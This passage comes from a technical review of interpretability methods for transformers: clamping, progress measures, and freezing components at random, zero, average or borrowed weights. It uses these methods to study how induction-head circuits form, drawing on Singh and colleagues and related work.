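The usual alternative to clamping is a progress measure, a quantity computed from the checkpoints of an ordinary run. In the toy model, Singh and colleagues set b and c to their targets at each checkpoint and measured the loss. This measure of a's progress showed a phase change, even though a develops smoothly when b and c are clamped throughout training. They found the same discrepancy in the transformer. Perfecting the induction head's attention at each checkpoint correctly showed that copying developed early, but made its development look sudden.

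In the one-number version, when b and c are at 0.1, a receives a hundredth of the gradient it would get if they were at 1. In the ordinary run, a takes 5 units of time to go from 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.12 when b and c are clamped at 1. The progress measure records a real stall in a but can't show that b and c cause it. This is why Singh and colleagues call progress measures correlational, even when each one involves an intervention on a checkpoint.

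This is a good argument for clamping when the question is why a part develops late. Checkpoints are better evidence of when it develops in ordinary training, since a clamped run shows only how it would develop if the other parts worked perfectly. They also take less work, because a researcher needs only the saved weights and can try many measures on them. Singh and colleagues estimate that clamping uses about three times as much compute per iteration, but it could use less overall if the clamped network learns much faster.

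Progress measures may have found much the same parts as clamping did. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (Reddy, 2023) used them to trace the sudden appearance of an induction head to three nested components that the network learns in sequence. Singh and colleagues describe their three subcircuits as a different set from Reddy's, but Muşat and colleagues say that Reddy's three parameters correspond exactly to the three in their theory, which control attention to the previous token, matching, and copying to the output.

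### Redundant heads and heads with two jobs

Every second-layer head can learn the task alone, but later than the full network does. When Singh and colleagues trained Head 3 together with any one of the others, most of that delay disappeared and the loss curve came close to that of the full network. Across the five initialisations, heads that learned faster alone tended to become stronger in the full network, so the heads may be competing to reduce the same loss. Freezing one of them would then mostly change which head becomes strongest, and a small delay would be weak evidence of how much that head normally contributes.

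The first layer also has redundant heads. Heads 1, 2 and 5 all attend to the previous token, and each can support at least one of the strongest induction heads. This redundancy explains why a network can lose one such head without much harm, but not why supplying a perfect one hardly helps. If a lack of previous-token attention had been delaying the phase change, supplying it should have made the change happen sooner.

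A likelier explanation is that the sequences are very short. An untrained head spreads its attention roughly evenly over the current and earlier positions. It already gives the previous token a weight of about 1/2 at the first label and about 1/4 at the second, so the clamp can only double or quadruple the signal. In Muşat and colleagues' theory, the signal from an untrained first layer shrinks in proportion to 1/N with N labelled examples, and this weak signal makes the model learn the match later. The same clamp should therefore help much more with 30 examples than with two.

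Clamping several first-layer heads to the previous token also made little difference, but clamping all eight slowed learning severely. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of these heads normally help the network learn to copy, and that clamping them prevents this. Ablations of the trained network fit this explanation. The table shows accuracy after removing groups of first-layer heads while restoring either the second layer's attention patterns or its values from an intact run.

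| First-layer heads removed | Attention patterns restored | Values restored |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 5 (previous-token heads) | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| 0, 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads mainly affect where the second layer attends, and the other five affect what it copies. Clamping all eight adds more previous-token attention, which the network already has, and removes the other five heads' own attention patterns, which it also uses. The ablations can't prove that this slowed learning, because they were done on a trained network. Clamping only the other five heads during training would test this more directly, as would clamping all eight to an unrelated fixed pattern.

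The function of an attention head can also change during training. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a similar network on data where each character kept the same label throughout. The network first used an induction circuit and later switched to a strategy based on memorised labels. The second layer hardly changed, while the first-layer heads went from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. The network learned induction much more slowly on data that only induction could solve, apparently because learning the memorisation strategy had helped train parts that both strategies needed. They model this by adding a fourth vector d to the toy model, so that the products abc and dbc compete but share b and c. Singh (2025), in *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning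 in transformers*, describes the two strategies as sharing two of the three subcircuits. Freezing a component that seems to serve only memorisation could therefore delay the formation of an induction circuit.

### Later work on the same circuit

Muşat and colleagues provide the closest theoretical support for three interacting parts. Their two-layer transformer keeps the original vectors and the attention outputs separate instead of adding them together. They prove that 19 numbers are enough to describe its training if all weights start at zero and the data are sufficiently symmetric. Three of these numbers make up the induction head. Holding the other 16 at zero hardly changed the learning curve, apart from speeding up learning slightly. When only the three are trained, copying emerges first, then matching, and finally attention to the previous token, which develops quickly once the other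 two are in place. The loss still drops suddenly in this network, so separating the vectors is not enough to remove a phase change. But the separation means the network doesn't have to learn step 2, so the theory can't be used to test whether steps 1 and 2 belong together.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, needed only two main parameters, one for attention to the previous token and one for matching. This isn't evidence against a separate copying subcircuit, because their simplified transformer can output whatever it retrieves without learning to copy. They trained it on random sequences in which each state depends on the one before, and found that the plateau is not quite a saddle, because weak correlations in the data push training towards the induction circuit. One of these correlations acts directly on previous-token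 attention, and they removed it by randomly redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence. The matching parameter still grew in proportion to time t, but previous-token attention now grew in proportion to t², because it could grow only as matching developed. This is direct evidence that one part drives another, obtained without clamping either part.

Other recent experiments confirm that the circuit exists but don't repeat the clamps. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second appeared together around step 200, as the loss dropped. *Patterning* (2026) changed the weight of certain tokens when training small language models. Giving more weight to tokens that follow the induction pattern made the heads form earlier and become stronger, while suppressing those tokens almost entirely prevented the heads from forming.

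The heads that make up the circuit depend on the initial weights and can change later in training. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, found sharp boundaries between initial values that lead to one induction circuit and those that lead to another. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked induction heads in three language models. In OLMoE, one of the three, the two strongest heads at the time of formation attended to the induction target 165 and 156 times as much as uniform attention would, but by the end of training these figures had fallen to 3 and 1. In Singh and colleagues' small network, the strongest head at the end had also been the first to emerge. In a larger model, a researcher who picks heads from the final checkpoint could miss the ones that did the computation when the circuit formed.

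## Training transformers with frozen random attention

A researcher can freeze a component at its random initial weights throughout training, rather than clamping a step of the circuit at its ideal behaviour, and see whether the circuit still forms. It often does. For example, transformers can form induction heads even when the query and key matrices never change.

### Three partly frozen transformers

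*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) compares an ordinary transformer with three variants. The first freezes the query and key matrices at their initial values and trains everything else. The second freezes the feed-forward layers instead. The third, MixiT, has no queries or keys. Its heads combine positions using a fixed random matrix, so the attention pattern doesn't depend on the tokens.

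Two of the tasks require induction. In the retrieval task, the network is given up to 30 pairs of keys and values, then one of the keys again, and has to output that key's value. The k-hop task chains up to 16 induction steps. In the sequence a d c a d a, for example, the most recent earlier a was followed by d, and the previous d was followed by c, so two hops from the final a lead to c.

| Variant | k-hop accuracy | Retrieval accuracy | Loss on Wikitext-103 | Loss on FineWeb-Edu |
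|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 99.99% | 100% | 2.78 | 3.05 |
| Frozen feed-forward layers | 99.89% | 100% | – | – |
| Frozen queries and keys | 96.73% | 97.01% | 3.07 | 3.16 |
| Fixed random patterns | 48.58% | 11.24% | 3.73 | 4.08 |

The attention maps of a network with frozen queries and keys show the familiar pair of a previous-token head and an induction head.

Dong and colleagues also call this variant competitive at language modelling. That is fair for FineWeb-Edu, where the variant's perplexity is about 12 per cent higher than the ordinary network's, but overstated for Wikitext-103, where it is a third higher.

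MixiT's poor scores with fixed attention patterns suggest that attention has to depend on the tokens, which makes sense because the matching key can be anywhere in the sequence. But MixiT also has no softmax, so its mixing weights can be negative, and it encodes position differently from the model with frozen query and key weights. A cleaner control would keep that model's frozen weights, softmax and position encoding, but compute the attention scores from the same constant vector at every position.

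### How frozen matrices can match tokens

Even with frozen query and key matrices, as Dong and colleagues point out, attention can change through the vectors that enter them. Leaving out a constant, the score between positions i and j is

score = h(i)ᵀ · M · h(j), where M = W_Qᵀ · W_K

Freezing the queries and keys fixes only M.

In the induction circuit, the final position holds the embedding of the current character, e(A). The previous-token head has copied some character X to each label's position, passing it through its value and output matrices. If C is the product of those two matrices, the part of the score that matters is

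e(A)ᵀ · M · C · e(X)

The score should be high when X is A and low otherwise. M is random, but training can find a C that undoes it, such as C = c · Mᵀ with c > 0. The score is then c times the dot product of Mᵀe(A) and Mᵀe(X). For matching characters, this is c times a squared length, which is positive. For different characters, it tends to be close to zero, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

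For example, in two dimensions, let e(A) = (1, 0) and e(B) = (0, 1), and let M have the rows (0.1, −0.3) and (0.2, 0.1).

| Current character | Copied character | Score if C is the identity | Score if C = 100 · Mᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.1 | 10 |
| A | B | −0.3 | −1 |
| B | A | 0.2 | −1 |
| B | B | 0.1 | 5 |

At first, B attends slightly more to a copied A than to a copied B. With the trained C, the correct position gets more than 99.7 per cent of the attention in both cases, although M is unchanged. The factor of 100 compensates for the small scale of the frozen matrix. In a real transformer, normalisation limits how much C can compensate, but the trainable gain in front of the frozen matrices can help.

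Attending to the previous token requires a different mechanism. Dong and colleagues use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. If all token embeddings share a component, it adds to each attention score a term that depends only on the distance between the two positions. Training can adjust this component until the term peaks at a distance of one in some head.

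Dong and colleagues prove that a single layer with frozen random queries and keys can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences if the inputs are bounded and each output depends only on earlier tokens. The proof combines heads, treating each as a random feature, but it doesn't limit how many are needed or show that gradient descent would find the solution. The trained networks are therefore more useful evidence.

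### The supply of random features

Wide networks make much better use of frozen weights than narrow ones do. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze everything in a two-layer transformer except the input embeddings and the output layer. The table gives median accuracies over ten random starts.

| Task | Frozen, width 1,024 | Frozen, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
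|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Balancing parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

A researcher who froze a network's internal weights and trained the rest on modular addition would find that learning in those weights is essential at some widths and unnecessary at others.

Zhong and Andreas explain the successes by subspace selection, in which the trained embeddings steer the computation into a few directions where the random network already does something useful. Their best evidence comes from training frozen networks of width 512 to imitate small random transformers. The frozen networks could imitate targets of up to about 12 dimensions, but the error rose sharply at 16 and again at 32. Measurements of how much variance lies in a few directions give less clear support. On modular addition,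 ten directions account for 73 per cent of the variance in the frozen network's embeddings and 42 per cent in the fully trained network's. On retrieval, after the first layer, ten directions account for 30 per cent of the variance in the frozen network and 84 per cent in the fully trained one.

Dong and colleagues found that such a network's accuracy on decimal addition fell from 100 per cent with two layers to 23.53 per cent with eight. They attribute the drop to the vectors at different positions becoming more alike as they pass through random layers.

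The useful attention can also be weaker than in a trained network. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) reports that a transformer with frozen random attention learned to compare two strings of bits. It attended to the right pair of bits, but less sharply than a network whose attention was trained on text and then frozen.

### Learning that is unnecessary but still used

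The success of frozen queries and keys shows that learning in those matrices is not required for induction. It doesn't show that they contribute nothing when they do learn. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, provide the data to show the difference. They trained one-layer transformers on three tasks: adding 7 to a three-digit number digit by digit, adding two numbers modulo 113, and counting how often each token occurs in a sequence of ten. In some runs they froze either attention or the feed-forward layer at its random initial weights. They also trained networks normally and then removed one of the two. These are the average accuracies over five seeds for standard, or dense, feed-forward layers:

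| Task | Attention frozen | Feed-forward frozen | Attention removed after ordinary training | Feed-forward removed after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 7 | 100% | 100% | 32.3% | 11.9% |
| Modular addition | 100% | 3.9% | 0.88% | 1.3% |
| Counting | 98.3% | 96.6% | 19.2% | 11.5% |

On the first task, the network reaches 100 per cent accuracy without any learning in the feed-forward layer. But an ordinary network relies heavily on that layer, and removing it leaves the network barely better than guessing one of ten digits.

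In modular addition, by contrast, the network needs attention but doesn't need to train it. The network gives its answer at the position of the equals sign, which can receive the two numbers only through attention. Even an untrained head passes on a random blend of the two numbers, which the other parts of the network can learn to use.

Smithline and Mascioli say that attention solves the task alone in the runs with a frozen feed-forward layer. This claim is slightly too strong, because the rest of the network may use the frozen layer's random output.

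Spare capacity can also hide what training a component contributes, because a network larger than the task requires may score perfectly even with that component frozen. When Dong and colleagues trained small networks to memorise random associations, the ordinary network learned all of them, but the one with frozen queries and keys learned only 69 per cent, although freezing had removed just 8 per cent of its trainable weights. The network with frozen feed-forward layers learned 19 per cent. Larger networks learned 100 per cent whether or not their queries and keys were frozen.

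### Why frozen gated layers sometimes succeed

The frozen dense layer failed at modular addition, but a frozen gated layer reached 58.5 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 46.4 points. The difference probably comes from multiplication. Networks often solve modular addition by representing numbers as angles and using identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

This takes products of something computed from a and something computed from b. Attention mainly adds vectors together. A dense feed-forward layer computes W_down · σ(W_up · x), where σ is a simple nonlinear function, so it has to build the products out of the curvature of σ. A gated layer contains a multiplication from the start:

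W_down · (σ(W_gate · x) ⊙ W_up · x)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If x contains information about both a and b, some of these products combine the two even when all the matrices are random. Smithline and Mascioli suggest that the random products occasionally provide a basis that attention can use.

The word "occasionally" matters because the average is misleading. Three runs at 97 per cent and two at 1 per cent would have a mean of 58.6 and a standard deviation of 47, so the five seeds probably split into successes and failures. When runs split this way, the number that succeeded is more informative than the mean.

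Zhong and Andreas's wider network solved modular addition with frozen dense layers, so the 3.9 per cent is not a general limit on such layers either. On Smithline and Mascioli's version of the task, only 12 of 20 dense networks solved it within 40,000 passes through the data, even with ordinary training. If frozen runs failed at the same rate, all five would fail about 1 per cent of the time, so freezing almost certainly made failure more likely. But some of the frozen runs might have succeeded with more training.

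Weight decay is another possible cause. With the learning rate of 0.001 and decay of 1.0 used for this task, a layer "frozen" by setting its gradients to zero would shrink to almost zero over 40,000 steps. The results rule this out for attention and the gated layers, since networks with frozen attention reached 100 per cent and some with frozen gated layers succeeded. The same code presumably held the dense layers constant too.

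### Capacity and learned specialisation

Freezing a component reduces the number of weights that can adapt and prevents the component from specialising. Smithline and Mascioli separate these effects in networks that divide the feed-forward layer into four smaller ones, called experts, and use a router to send each token to one expert. In an ordinary network of this kind, attention does more of the computation than in a dense network. Without the feed-forward part, accuracy on adding 7 is 44.3 per cent, compared with 11.9 per cent for the dense network.

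This could happen because each token has access to a smaller layer, because different tokens go to different experts, or because the router learns a useful division of labour. To test the first explanation, the experts can be replaced with a single trainable layer the size of one expert. Networks trained this way kept 23.7 per cent accuracy when that layer was removed, so reduced capacity explains about 12 points of the 32-point gap. To test the third, the router can be frozen at random weights. Networks with a frozen router kept 49.1 per cent, slightly more than those with a trained router. Smithline and Mascioli conclude that dividing tokens among experts accounts for the remaining 21 or so points and that learned routing adds nothing detectable.

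The claim about capacity is convincing, especially since giving each token two experts lowered the figure from 44.3 to 18.7 per cent. The claim about routing is less certain, because the standard deviations of 12.5 and 9.5 points over five seeds are large enough that learned routing could add about ten points.

Networks learned modular addition faster when the router was trained. All five networks with a trained router solved the task within about 10,000 passes through the data. With a frozen random router, four solved it after roughly 25,000 to 40,000 passes, and one never did. But freezing the router hardly changed how the finished networks divided the computation between attention and the feed-forward layer.

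The narrow-layer control also works for other freezing experiments. If freezing a feed-forward layer delays a circuit's formation, the researcher can train a network with a much smaller, trainable feed-forward layer. A similar delay would suggest that the frozen network lacked capacity, not that it needed the particular function the full layer usually learns.

### Separate hyperparameter searches

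Dong and colleagues searched for the best settings separately for each variant. For retrieval, they searched 216 combinations of the number of layers and heads, the width, the learning rate and the batch size. Searching separately avoids the problem in the two-weight model, where a frozen run looked slow only because it shared the ordinary run's learning rate.

A hyperparameter search also hides what the frozen network needed to succeed. The best MixiT model for decimal addition had eight layers and 64 heads, the most the search allowed for each. Every extra head adds another random pattern, so the result shows only that a large collection of fixed patterns is sufficient. The best score doesn't show how many other settings failed, so a frozen network that works at two settings can look as robust as an ordinary one that works at a hundred. Final scores also don't show whether freezing delayed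 the circuit's formation.

Dong and colleagues also compared the variants on retrieval with the size fixed at two layers, four heads and a width of 1,024, tuning only the learning rate. Accuracy fell sooner in the network with frozen queries and keys as the number of pairs grew. On FineWeb-Edu, they compared this network with the ordinary one at identical settings and found a loss gap of about 0.1, so the close result there doesn't depend on separate tuning.

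*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) describes freezing one layer of a two-layer transformer for the first 1,000 steps. In one run, addition appeared 8,000 steps earlier when the input layer was frozen and 14,000 steps later when the output layer was frozen. With another seed, both interventions delayed it. The paper's tables give no spread across seeds, which matters a great deal for any claim about timing.

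### Detecting compensation

A model can score as well with some weights frozen as with none frozen because its other weights compensate. Aguilar, for instance, taught a language model 150 invented facts. The model picked the right answer 98.8 per cent of the time when all its weights were trained, and 99.0 per cent when its attention weights were frozen. These scores can't show whether attention helped to store the facts when all the weights were trained.

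A model with two parallel components shows how compensation arises. Let the output be f = u + v, with a target of 1, and let u learn nine times as fast as v:

du/dt = 9 · (1 − f)

dv/dt = 1 − f

If u and v both start at 0 in the ordinary run, they end at u = 0.9 and v = 0.1. If u is frozen at 0, v grows to 1 and the final output is the same. In the ordinary run, v stays small because u removes most of the error that would make v grow. The error shrinks as e^(−10t) in the ordinary run but only as e^(−t) in the frozen one. The gradient for v is therefore the same in both runs at first, but by t = 0.26 it is about ten times as large in the frozen run.

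Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, observed something very similar in networks that combine attention with recurrent layers, which compress earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size. Their small model had to copy five digits across a gap of 64 or 8,192 spaces. Normally the recurrent layers came to do most of the retrieval. When the researchers froze these layers partway through training, the attention layers' contribution to retrieval rose sharply, and the attention layers' gradients gradually grew to about ten times their size in the ordinary run.

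The gradients are the weaker evidence, because any intervention that keeps the loss high can enlarge them, and under Adam a larger gradient barely increases the step size. Shen and colleagues' retrieval score is a more direct measure. They run the network on two inputs that differ in one digit, replace a layer's output at the prediction position with its output from the other input, and measure how far the correct digit's lead over the other digit falls. A layer with a high score carries information about which digit to copy.

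A researcher can use such a score to locate the circuit in the frozen run and compare it with the circuit in an ordinary run with the same initial weights and data. The search should cover the whole network, because another head may have taken over the role, as any second-layer head could in Singh and colleagues' network. Heads with the same number don't correspond across seeds, so Smithline and Mascioli rank the heads within each run by their contribution before averaging.

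Measuring how much the other weights moved also helps. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) tracks retrieval heads by how sharply they attend to the relevant token and by how far their query and key matrices are from their final values. These heads developed more slowly in models where other layers could attend to the last 2,048 tokens. When comparing a frozen run with an ordinary one, distance from the shared initial weights is more useful than distance from the final weights, because the two runs end with different weights.

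Movement in the trained weights doesn't by itself prove that they are compensating for the frozen ones. In the two-weight model, a grew when b was frozen, but only to supply the missing scale. Frozen queries and keys allow a more specific test. If the previous-token head learns to undo the random matrix M, its value–output product C should resemble the transpose of the initial M in the frozen run, and resemble it much less in an ordinary run, where M also changes.

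Finally, the researcher can remove the frozen component from the trained network. If accuracy collapses, the other components have learned to use its random output, whereas if accuracy holds up, they perform the task without it. *Not all parameters are born equal* (2020) uses a related control during training, replacing the frozen random weights with identity matrices to see how much the random transformation matters. If two components can each compensate for the other, freezing both at once can also expose this.

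## Freezing a layer at borrowed weights

Transformers with frozen random attention keep the frozen components at their initial weights, but a researcher can freeze a component at any value, including zero or weights borrowed from a donor, a network that has already trained. Borrowing gives the rest of the new network a finished component to work with from the first step. In the two-weight network f = ab, freezing one factor at its initial value slowed learning, while freezing the same factor at its final value sped it up. In a transformer, borrowed weights can also fail to fit the network that receives them.

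The seed in the table is the number that determines a network's random initial weights, so two networks with the same seed start out identical.

| Frozen value | Question the run can answer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Can the circuit form without the component? | The network also loses capacity |
| Initial weights | Can it form if the component never learns? | The component still adds its random output |
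| Mid-training weights | Does the component's later learning matter? | The other weights may not fit that checkpoint |
| Final weights, same seed | Do the other parts learn faster once this part is finished? | The weights reflect the donor's whole training |
| Final weights, another seed | Does any finished version of the part help? | The new network may read from the wrong directions |
| Final weights, another task | Can two abilities share the part? | The donor may have had both abilities at some point |
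| Average attention pattern | Does attention have to depend on the tokens? | The other heads can adapt |

Even freezing a head's weights at zero has different effects depending on which matrix is zero. A head with a zero output matrix contributes nothing, but one with a zero query matrix still passes on information, because it gives every position the same score and so averages over the earlier tokens.

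### Zero or initial values

Early experiments on lottery tickets showed that freezing weights at zero is not a neutral choice. A lottery ticket is a small subnetwork that can train to full accuracy on its own. To find one, researchers train a network, set its smallest weights to zero, return the others to their initial values, and train again with the zeros frozen. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) repeated this procedure in small image classifiers but froze the discarded weights at their initial values instead of at zero. The networks did significantly worse, except perhaps when nearly all the weights were frozen.

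Zhou and colleagues suspected that zero worked well because the procedure discards weights that end up small, and most of these had been shrinking during training. Freezing them at zero therefore gives the network part of the result of training. To test this, they froze each discarded weight at zero if it had moved towards zero during training, and at its initial value otherwise. A weight that goes from 0.05 to 0.01 ends up closer to zero than to its initial value, but one that goes from 0.01 to 0.03 ends up closer to its initial value. This rule matched the original procedure when few weights were frozen and beat it when many were. Zeroing the right weights in an untrained network brought it to 80 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, where guessing gives 10 per cent.

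When freezing weights at zero works better than freezing them at their initial values, the reason may be that zero happens to be closer to the values training was moving them toward. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2024), in *Partial Search in a Frozen Network is Enough*, removed this bias by choosing the frozen weights at random. They didn't train the weights, and only searched for a good subnetwork among random ones. Neither value was better in general. With 80 per cent of the weights frozen and a target of removing half of all weights, the best split was 40 per cent of all weights frozen at zero and 40 per cent at their initial values. For sparser targets, more of the frozen weights should be zero.

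Later work tested which information in trained weights helps a new network. Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Sign-In to the Lottery*, pruned 90 per cent of the weights of an image classifier and retrained the rest from different starting points. With one pruning method, the original network had an accuracy of 74.7 per cent. Starting from the trained weights' signs with random sizes gave 74.9 per cent, while starting from their sizes with random signs gave 70.9 per cent, close to the 70.6 per cent from a fully random start. In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), two convolutional networks did about as well as the original ticket when the kept positions were shuffled within each layer, or when the initial weights were replaced. They apparently needed little more from the ticket than the share of weights to keep in each layer. A small vision transformer lost more from the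 same changes.

Borrowing a whole layer raises the same question, because the layer might help through the function it computes or only through the size of its weights.

### A finished first layer that fits only some networks

Singh and colleagues tried borrowed weights before activation clamps. They trained networks from seeds 5, 6 and 7 on the labelling task, and all three learned induction circuits with several previous-token heads in the first layer. They then started a new network from seed 5, froze all its weights through the first layer at the final values from one of the three trained networks, and trained only the later weights.

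The network learned much faster with the first layer from seed 5 than with those from seeds 6 and 7, even though all three donor layers attend to the previous token and copy it forward. This suggests that the second layer needs more from the first than that copying. With a single donor, the estimated benefit of a finished first layer would have depended on which seed the researcher picked.

Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to routing: the second layer has to read from the directions in which the first layer writes, and the task doesn't favour any particular ones. Suppose the first layer produces the vector h and the second layer computes its key as W_K · h. For any rotation R, a first layer that produces R · h works equally well with a second layer that uses W_K · Rᵀ, because

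(W_K · Rᵀ) · (R · h) = W_K · h

Both pairs compute the same function. A mixed pair computes W_K · R · h, which is generally useless until W_K has adapted.

The second layer in this experiment was untrained, so it had not yet learned to read from any donor. The same-seed donor probably fits it better because that donor's own second layer started at the same weights. The donor's first layer received its gradients through that second layer, so it learned to write in directions that the starting weights already read. The residual stream has 64 dimensions, so two random directions typically overlap by 1/√64, or about 0.13. If the same-seed first layer had an overlap of 0.5 with what the second layer initially reads, the second layer would start with four times as strong a signal as it would from a random direction.

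However, the experiment had only one recipient, so it can't rule out that the first layer from seed 5 is easier for any second layer to read.

### How much the internal directions differ

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, measured the mismatch between nine 70-million-weight Pythia models trained from different seeds. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features, on the residual stream of one model and applied it to the others. From the third of the six layers onwards, its reconstructions were worse than a constant guess. McCann then found the single rotation that best mapped the activations of each of the other models onto those of the first. After this rotation, the same autoencoder recovered 85 to 99 per cent of the variance. The rotations were large, with an average distance from the identity matrix of 31.99,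 compared with about √(2 · 512) = 32 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions.

Recovered variance can be high even when the features don't match. In a smaller model that McCann trained on sequences of brackets, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored 94 to 98 per cent. A better test is whether a feature responds to the same tokens in both models. On this test, the average correlation in the Pythia models was below 0.08 in every layer before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Rotation therefore explains a good part of the mismatch, but rotation alone may not make a donor fit completely.

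Sharing the embeddings and output weights does not prevent the problem. When McCann froze both at the same values in several bracket models, the layers in between still differed by nearly random rotations.

Even two checkpoints from the same run can have mismatched internal representations. An autoencoder trained on one Pythia model at step 3,000 failed on the same model at step 143,000, but a rotation restored much of its accuracy. So a donor from late in training may fit an early recipient badly, even if they share a seed.

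This drift doesn't always prevent layers from working together. Singh and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from one run and replaced the second layer and output layer with their final versions. Checkpoints from after the initial plateau behaved almost as they had before the swap. Such a swap needs no training, so it is an easy way to check whether two checkpoints from a run are compatible.

### Borrowing a second layer from another task

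The same study used borrowed weights to test whether induction shares parts with the memorisation strategy that later replaces it. In the study's standard data, each of 12,800 characters has a fixed label, and every sequence includes a labelled example of the query character. The memorisation strategy still uses the sequence, because a second-layer head finds the query character's label there, even if that label is next to the wrong character, and copies it to the output.

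On induction-only data, in which the labels change at random between sequences, a network trained from scratch got stuck on a long plateau. When Singh and colleagues froze the second layer and the output layer at their final weights from the standard run, the network learned induction quickly. This is surprising because the network in the standard run had stopped using induction by the end of training.

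But the donor had used induction earlier, and Singh and colleagues point out that its final weights might still retain traces of it. They therefore trained another donor on memorisation-only data, where the sequence contains the correct label but no example of the query character, so induction can't help. They froze the second layer and output layer at weights from various checkpoints of this donor and again trained the rest on induction-only data.

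| Frozen second layer and output layer | Result on induction-only data |
|---|---|
| None | Long plateau |
| End of the standard run | Fast learning |
| Memorisation-only run, before about 9.8 million sequences | No learning |
| Memorisation-only run, 9.8 to 31.5 million sequences | Induction forms |
| Memorisation-only run, later | No learning |

Singh and colleagues suggest that the later checkpoints fail because the second layer has become too specialised for memorisation.

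The middle checkpoints are good evidence that the two strategies can share parts, since induction became learnable with a second layer that had never been used for it. Freezing alone can't explain this, because second layers from the early and late checkpoints were frozen in the same way and didn't help.

The table also shows that the concern about training history was justified. Using the final second layer from the standard run helps, but using the one from the memorisation-only run doesn't. Either the earlier induction phase left something useful in the layer's weights, or the standard data kept the layer usable by always including an example of the query character.

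A network from another experiment in the study could distinguish between these explanations. Singh and colleagues trained it on the standard data but prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token. Induction never appeared, and memorisation developed much as usual. If this network's final second layer also made induction easy to learn, the data would be the better explanation; otherwise, the induction phase would be.

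It is also unclear which part the strategies share, because the frozen block contains matching, copying and the output layer. Copying seems most likely, because more labels made it harder to learn in the earlier study, and here there are 12,800. One test would be to borrow only the value, output and final output matrices and let the query and key matrices learn. Shuffling the borrowed layer's weights into random positions would show whether their size alone makes a difference.

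The window's exact limits are less certain than its existence. They come from one memorisation-only run and a binary search, which works only if the useful checkpoints are consecutive.

Timing is a more serious problem for the claim that learning to memorise lets induction appear in ordinary training. In the standard run, induction was already near its peak after about 3 million sequences, but the memorisation-only second layer wasn't usable until 9.8 million. The two strategies may train the second layer faster together than memorisation does alone. The frozen runs don't test this, because the donor had finished its part of the training before the recipient started.

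Singh and colleagues also continued training the memorisation-only networks on the standard data with nothing frozen. Networks trained from early checkpoints temporarily used induction, but those trained from later checkpoints never did, because memorisation already solved the task. Freezing the second layer therefore shows whether induction can use that layer, but not whether the network would develop induction if it already had another solution.

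### Freezing attention at its average pattern

An experimenter can also borrow a head's typical behaviour instead of its weights. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* and called it selective attention freezing. Halfway through training a language model with 124 million weights, they recorded the attention patterns of all 144 heads on 32 sequences. They then chose the quarter of the heads whose patterns varied least and fixed each head's pattern at a close approximation of its average. The value and output matrices continued to learn, so these heads still moved information from the current text, but their attention patterns no longer depended on the tokens.

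The average is a natural choice because it is the fixed pattern closest to the real ones. If A is a head's pattern on a random input, Ā its average and P any fixed replacement, then the expected squared distance is

E‖A − P‖² = E‖A − Ā‖² + ‖P − Ā‖²

The first term on the right measures how much the head varies between inputs, and no choice of fixed pattern P can reduce it. The second term is zero when P is the average.

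A previous-token head's average attention pattern is almost the same as its pattern on any input, but an induction head's average is very different from its pattern on a given input. In the labelling task, the correct label comes first in half of the sequences and second in the other half, so a perfect induction head's average pattern gives each label a weight of one half. With this average pattern and no other induction head, the network would return to guessing between two labels.

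Fixing the chosen heads raised the final perplexity only slightly. The increase averaged 0.77 per cent over three seeds when a quarter of all heads were fixed, and was 2.5 per cent when half were. When Li and colleagues let the fitted patterns keep training but kept them independent of the tokens, perplexity improved by only 0.01 per cent.

A small rise in perplexity does not show that the average captures what these heads contribute. Li and colleagues compared five kinds of fixed pattern, including one based on random preferences for certain positions and distances. With a quarter of the heads fixed, all five raised perplexity by 0.66 to 0.78 per cent. The average did better than the random preferences at every rate and time tested, but the differences were small because the rest of the network had time to adapt.

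| Share of training completed when the patterns were fixed | Final rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.72% |
| 50% | 0.66% |
| 75% | 0.94% |
| 100% | 8.17% |

Fixing the patterns a quarter of the way through training initially raised perplexity by 2.7 per cent, but further training removed most of the increase. The last row is more relevant to what a head contributes in the finished network. The other rows show how well training can compensate for losing the head.

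Comparing fixed heads with removed heads helps to separate the effect of a head's attention pattern from the effect of having the head at all. When Li and colleagues removed half of the heads, perplexity rose by 3.0 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent when they fixed the same heads' attention at its average, so those heads were still useful with fixed attention. This result applies to heads that hardly responded to the tokens in the first place. The rise in perplexity from fixing a quarter of the heads nearly doubled when the heads were picked at random from the same layers.

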